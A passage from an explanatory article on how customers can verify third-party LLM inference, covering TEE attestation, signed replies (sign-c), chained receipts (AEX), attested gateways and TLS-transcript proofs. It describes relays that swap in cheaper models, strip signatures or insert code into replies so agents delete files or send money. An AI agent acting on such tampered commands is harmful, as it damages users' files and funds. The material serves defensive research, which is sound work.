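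A customer of 0GM-1.0 can get evidence about the software and weights in the TEE, with the limits that apply to any secret model. A customer of DeepSeek V4 Pro gets less evidence, even though that model's weights are public. The attested connection shows that her request went to Alibaba, but it cannot show that Alibaba loaded those weights.

The company that sells a TEE service may also not run it. Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) lists another company, Tinfoil, as the only provider behind the "GPU TEE" label. The customer needs an attestation from Tinfoil's machine, because one from Phala's gateway would show only how the gateway handled the request. NEAR AI publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service so anyone can work out the correct measurements. A customer of any of these services should look in the attestation for the model's hash, the measurement of the inference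 software and the key that signs the replies.

### Signatures from the provider

A provider can sign its replies without special hardware. It publishes a public key and signs each reply together with the request it received. A valid signature proves which company vouches for the answer. A relay cannot forge the provider's signature, so it cannot pass off another company's model as the claimed one. But the provider can also sign replies from a substitute model, so signatures don't stop it from rerouting requests itself.

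Signatures matter most for agents, because an altered reply can make an agent delete a file or send money. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 428 relays in which nine inserted code into replies and 17 used credentials that the survey's researchers had planted. Luo, Zhang and colleagues also checked 25 popular applications that could use a relay and found that 23 let the user set one up. They note that providers attach nothing to their replies that an agent could use to check where a command came from.

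The proposed remedy, sign-c, works like the signatures that protect email as it passes through other companies' servers. The provider signs the parts of a reply that the agent will execute, such as tool calls. A small program on the customer's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. The program also signs outgoing requests, so the provider can check that the relay did not alter them.

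Relays often make harmless changes to a reply's formatting, which would invalidate a signature on the exact text. The sign-c scheme first converts the command into a standard form that keeps everything affecting its execution. A dishonest relay might also remove the signature and pretend that the provider doesn't offer one, so the customer's program remembers which routes use signatures and reports an error if a signature is missing.

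Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on NewAPI, the open-source relay program that many shadow APIs use. Sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time. Its main limitation for detecting substitution is that it signs only commands, so a relay could leave the commands alone and have a cheaper model rewrite the explanation around them. For ordinary chat, the provider would have to sign the whole reply.

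### Chaining signatures across relays

Some relays change requests or replies for good reasons. A company's gateway might add a safety instruction to each prompt and remove phone numbers from each answer, and a signature on the whole message would then fail. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an extension to existing APIs that records such changes in signed receipts.

The customer's software asks for an attestation and can include a random number. In the simplest case, the provider returns a signature over a hash of the request and a hash of the reply. The request normally includes the model name. If a relay substituted the name of a cheaper model from the same provider, the provider would sign the altered request and the customer's check would fail.

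The customer can choose which fields the signature covers, since a gateway may need to add a tracking number. The signature should always cover the model name and the messages. It can also cover fields she left empty, so that a relay cannot fill them in unnoticed. AEX has a setting that makes the service return an error if it cannot provide the attestation.

For a reply that arrives in chunks, AEX links the hashes:

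$$\text{chain}_i = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{chain}_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i\big)$$

Hᵢ is a hash of chunk i and its position, and the vertical bars mean that one value follows the other. The chain starts from the hash of the request. Removing, reordering or altering any chunk changes the final value. The provider can also sign the chain partway through, so the customer can verify the first part of a reply even if the connection fails before the end.

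A trusted gateway that changes the request or the reply signs a receipt with the hashes from before and after the change. The customer follows the receipts from her original request to the one the provider received, and from the provider's reply to the text she received. If a hash doesn't match, someone made a change without signing for it.

These receipts show who made each change, but not whether the change was reasonable. A gateway that the customer trusts could replace the entire reply with another model's text and honestly sign for the change. The receipts contain hashes, so the customer may never see the original. She should accept signed changes to a reply only from companies she would trust to write it.

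Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights ran or that the provider used no hidden prompt. If the signer is malicious, the signature proves only that the signer issued it. Guan tested a prototype with simulated gateways and providers, so real protection would depend on model developers adopting the extension.

### Gateways that record the path

A customer may want to know which provider answered even if that provider signs nothing. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to run the part of a gateway that reads and routes requests. The gateway's operator still manages accounts and forwards data, but it handles the customer's messages only in encrypted form.

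The customer first attests the gateway much as described earlier, with a random number and keys tied to the measured software. She then sends her request with rules that specify which routes the gateway may use, which one it must try first, which failures allow a fallback, how many attempts it may make and which price list applies. Each route includes a provider, a model name, an account and a network address. The software also applies the operator's policy and uses only routes that both the customer and the operator allow.

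In Wang and Tian's example, the gateway must start with route A and may use route B only after a temporary failure at A:

| What happened | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A answered | Accept | A is the permitted start |
| A timed out, then B answered | Accept | A timeout allows the fallback |
| B answered first | Reject | The gateway must try A first |
| A failed permanently, then B answered | Reject | Only a temporary failure allows the fallback |
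| A timed out, then B answered from another address | Reject | The address is not the permitted one |

The gateway can change routes only before the first piece of the reply has reached the customer, so it never joins text from two providers in one reply. When the reply ends, it signs a record of every attempt, the complete text, the token usage and the charge. Suppose the prices per million tokens are $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. A late turn with 20,000 input tokens, 15,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens should then cost

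$$\frac{5{,}000\times 2 + 15{,}000\times 0.20 + 1{,}000\times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.023 \text{ dollars.}$$

The customer can recalculate the charge, although the token counts still come from the provider.

The operator controls the network around the TEE, so it could withhold the signed record. The customer would still have the text but could not confirm where it came from. An agent that needs this assurance should wait for the record before doing anything hard to undo.

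In controlled tests, the system added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile when it handled one request at a time. Wang and Tian also ran a prototype in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which completed 30 live requests. Each request had only one permitted route, so the live trial did not test the fallback rules.

The record proves which path the request took but not which weights ran. Wang and Tian assume that the provider is honest. Their system would catch a gateway that secretly called a cheaper provider, but not a provider that received the request at the correct address and then ran a substitute model. A customer who wants evidence of both path and weights needs an attested gateway and an attested model server. Phala's entry for DeepSeek V4 Flash appears to offer both, if its hashes cover the weights.

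### Proofs from the encrypted connection

A relay that calls OpenAI's or Anthropic's official server has an authenticated connection to it through TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. A recording of that connection can't prove to the customer what the server replied, because a TLS server signs only the opening exchange. After that, both ends protect their messages with the same secret keys, so the relay could use its keys to write a false reply and add it to the recording.

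TLS-transcript proofs solve this by splitting the relay's keys. In TLSNotary, an open-source project, the relay and a verifier jointly act as one end of the connection, and neither holds the complete keys while the connection is active. The relay has to commit to the encrypted reply before it gets the verifier's share of the keys, so it can then read the reply but no longer replace it. It can show the verifier the request and the answer while hiding its account password. The verifier could be the customer or a third party she trusts.

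A valid proof shows that the official server gave this answer to this request, including the model name. The provider does not have to sign anything or change its servers, which is a major advantage over AEX and sign-c. The main drawback is that the relay and the verifier have to encrypt the request together, which takes more work as the request gets longer. Late turns in a long session therefore take the most work to prove, because they resend the whole history.

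The attested connections from 0G Labs and from Wang and Tian's gateway serve the same purpose with less computation, because a TEE holds the keys and the customer trusts the chip maker instead of a joint computation. With either method, the relay has to provide evidence for every turn. Otherwise, it could call the official server for some turns and a substitute for the others. If the developer reroutes a request behind its own official address, the evidence will still be valid, because the answer still comes from that address.
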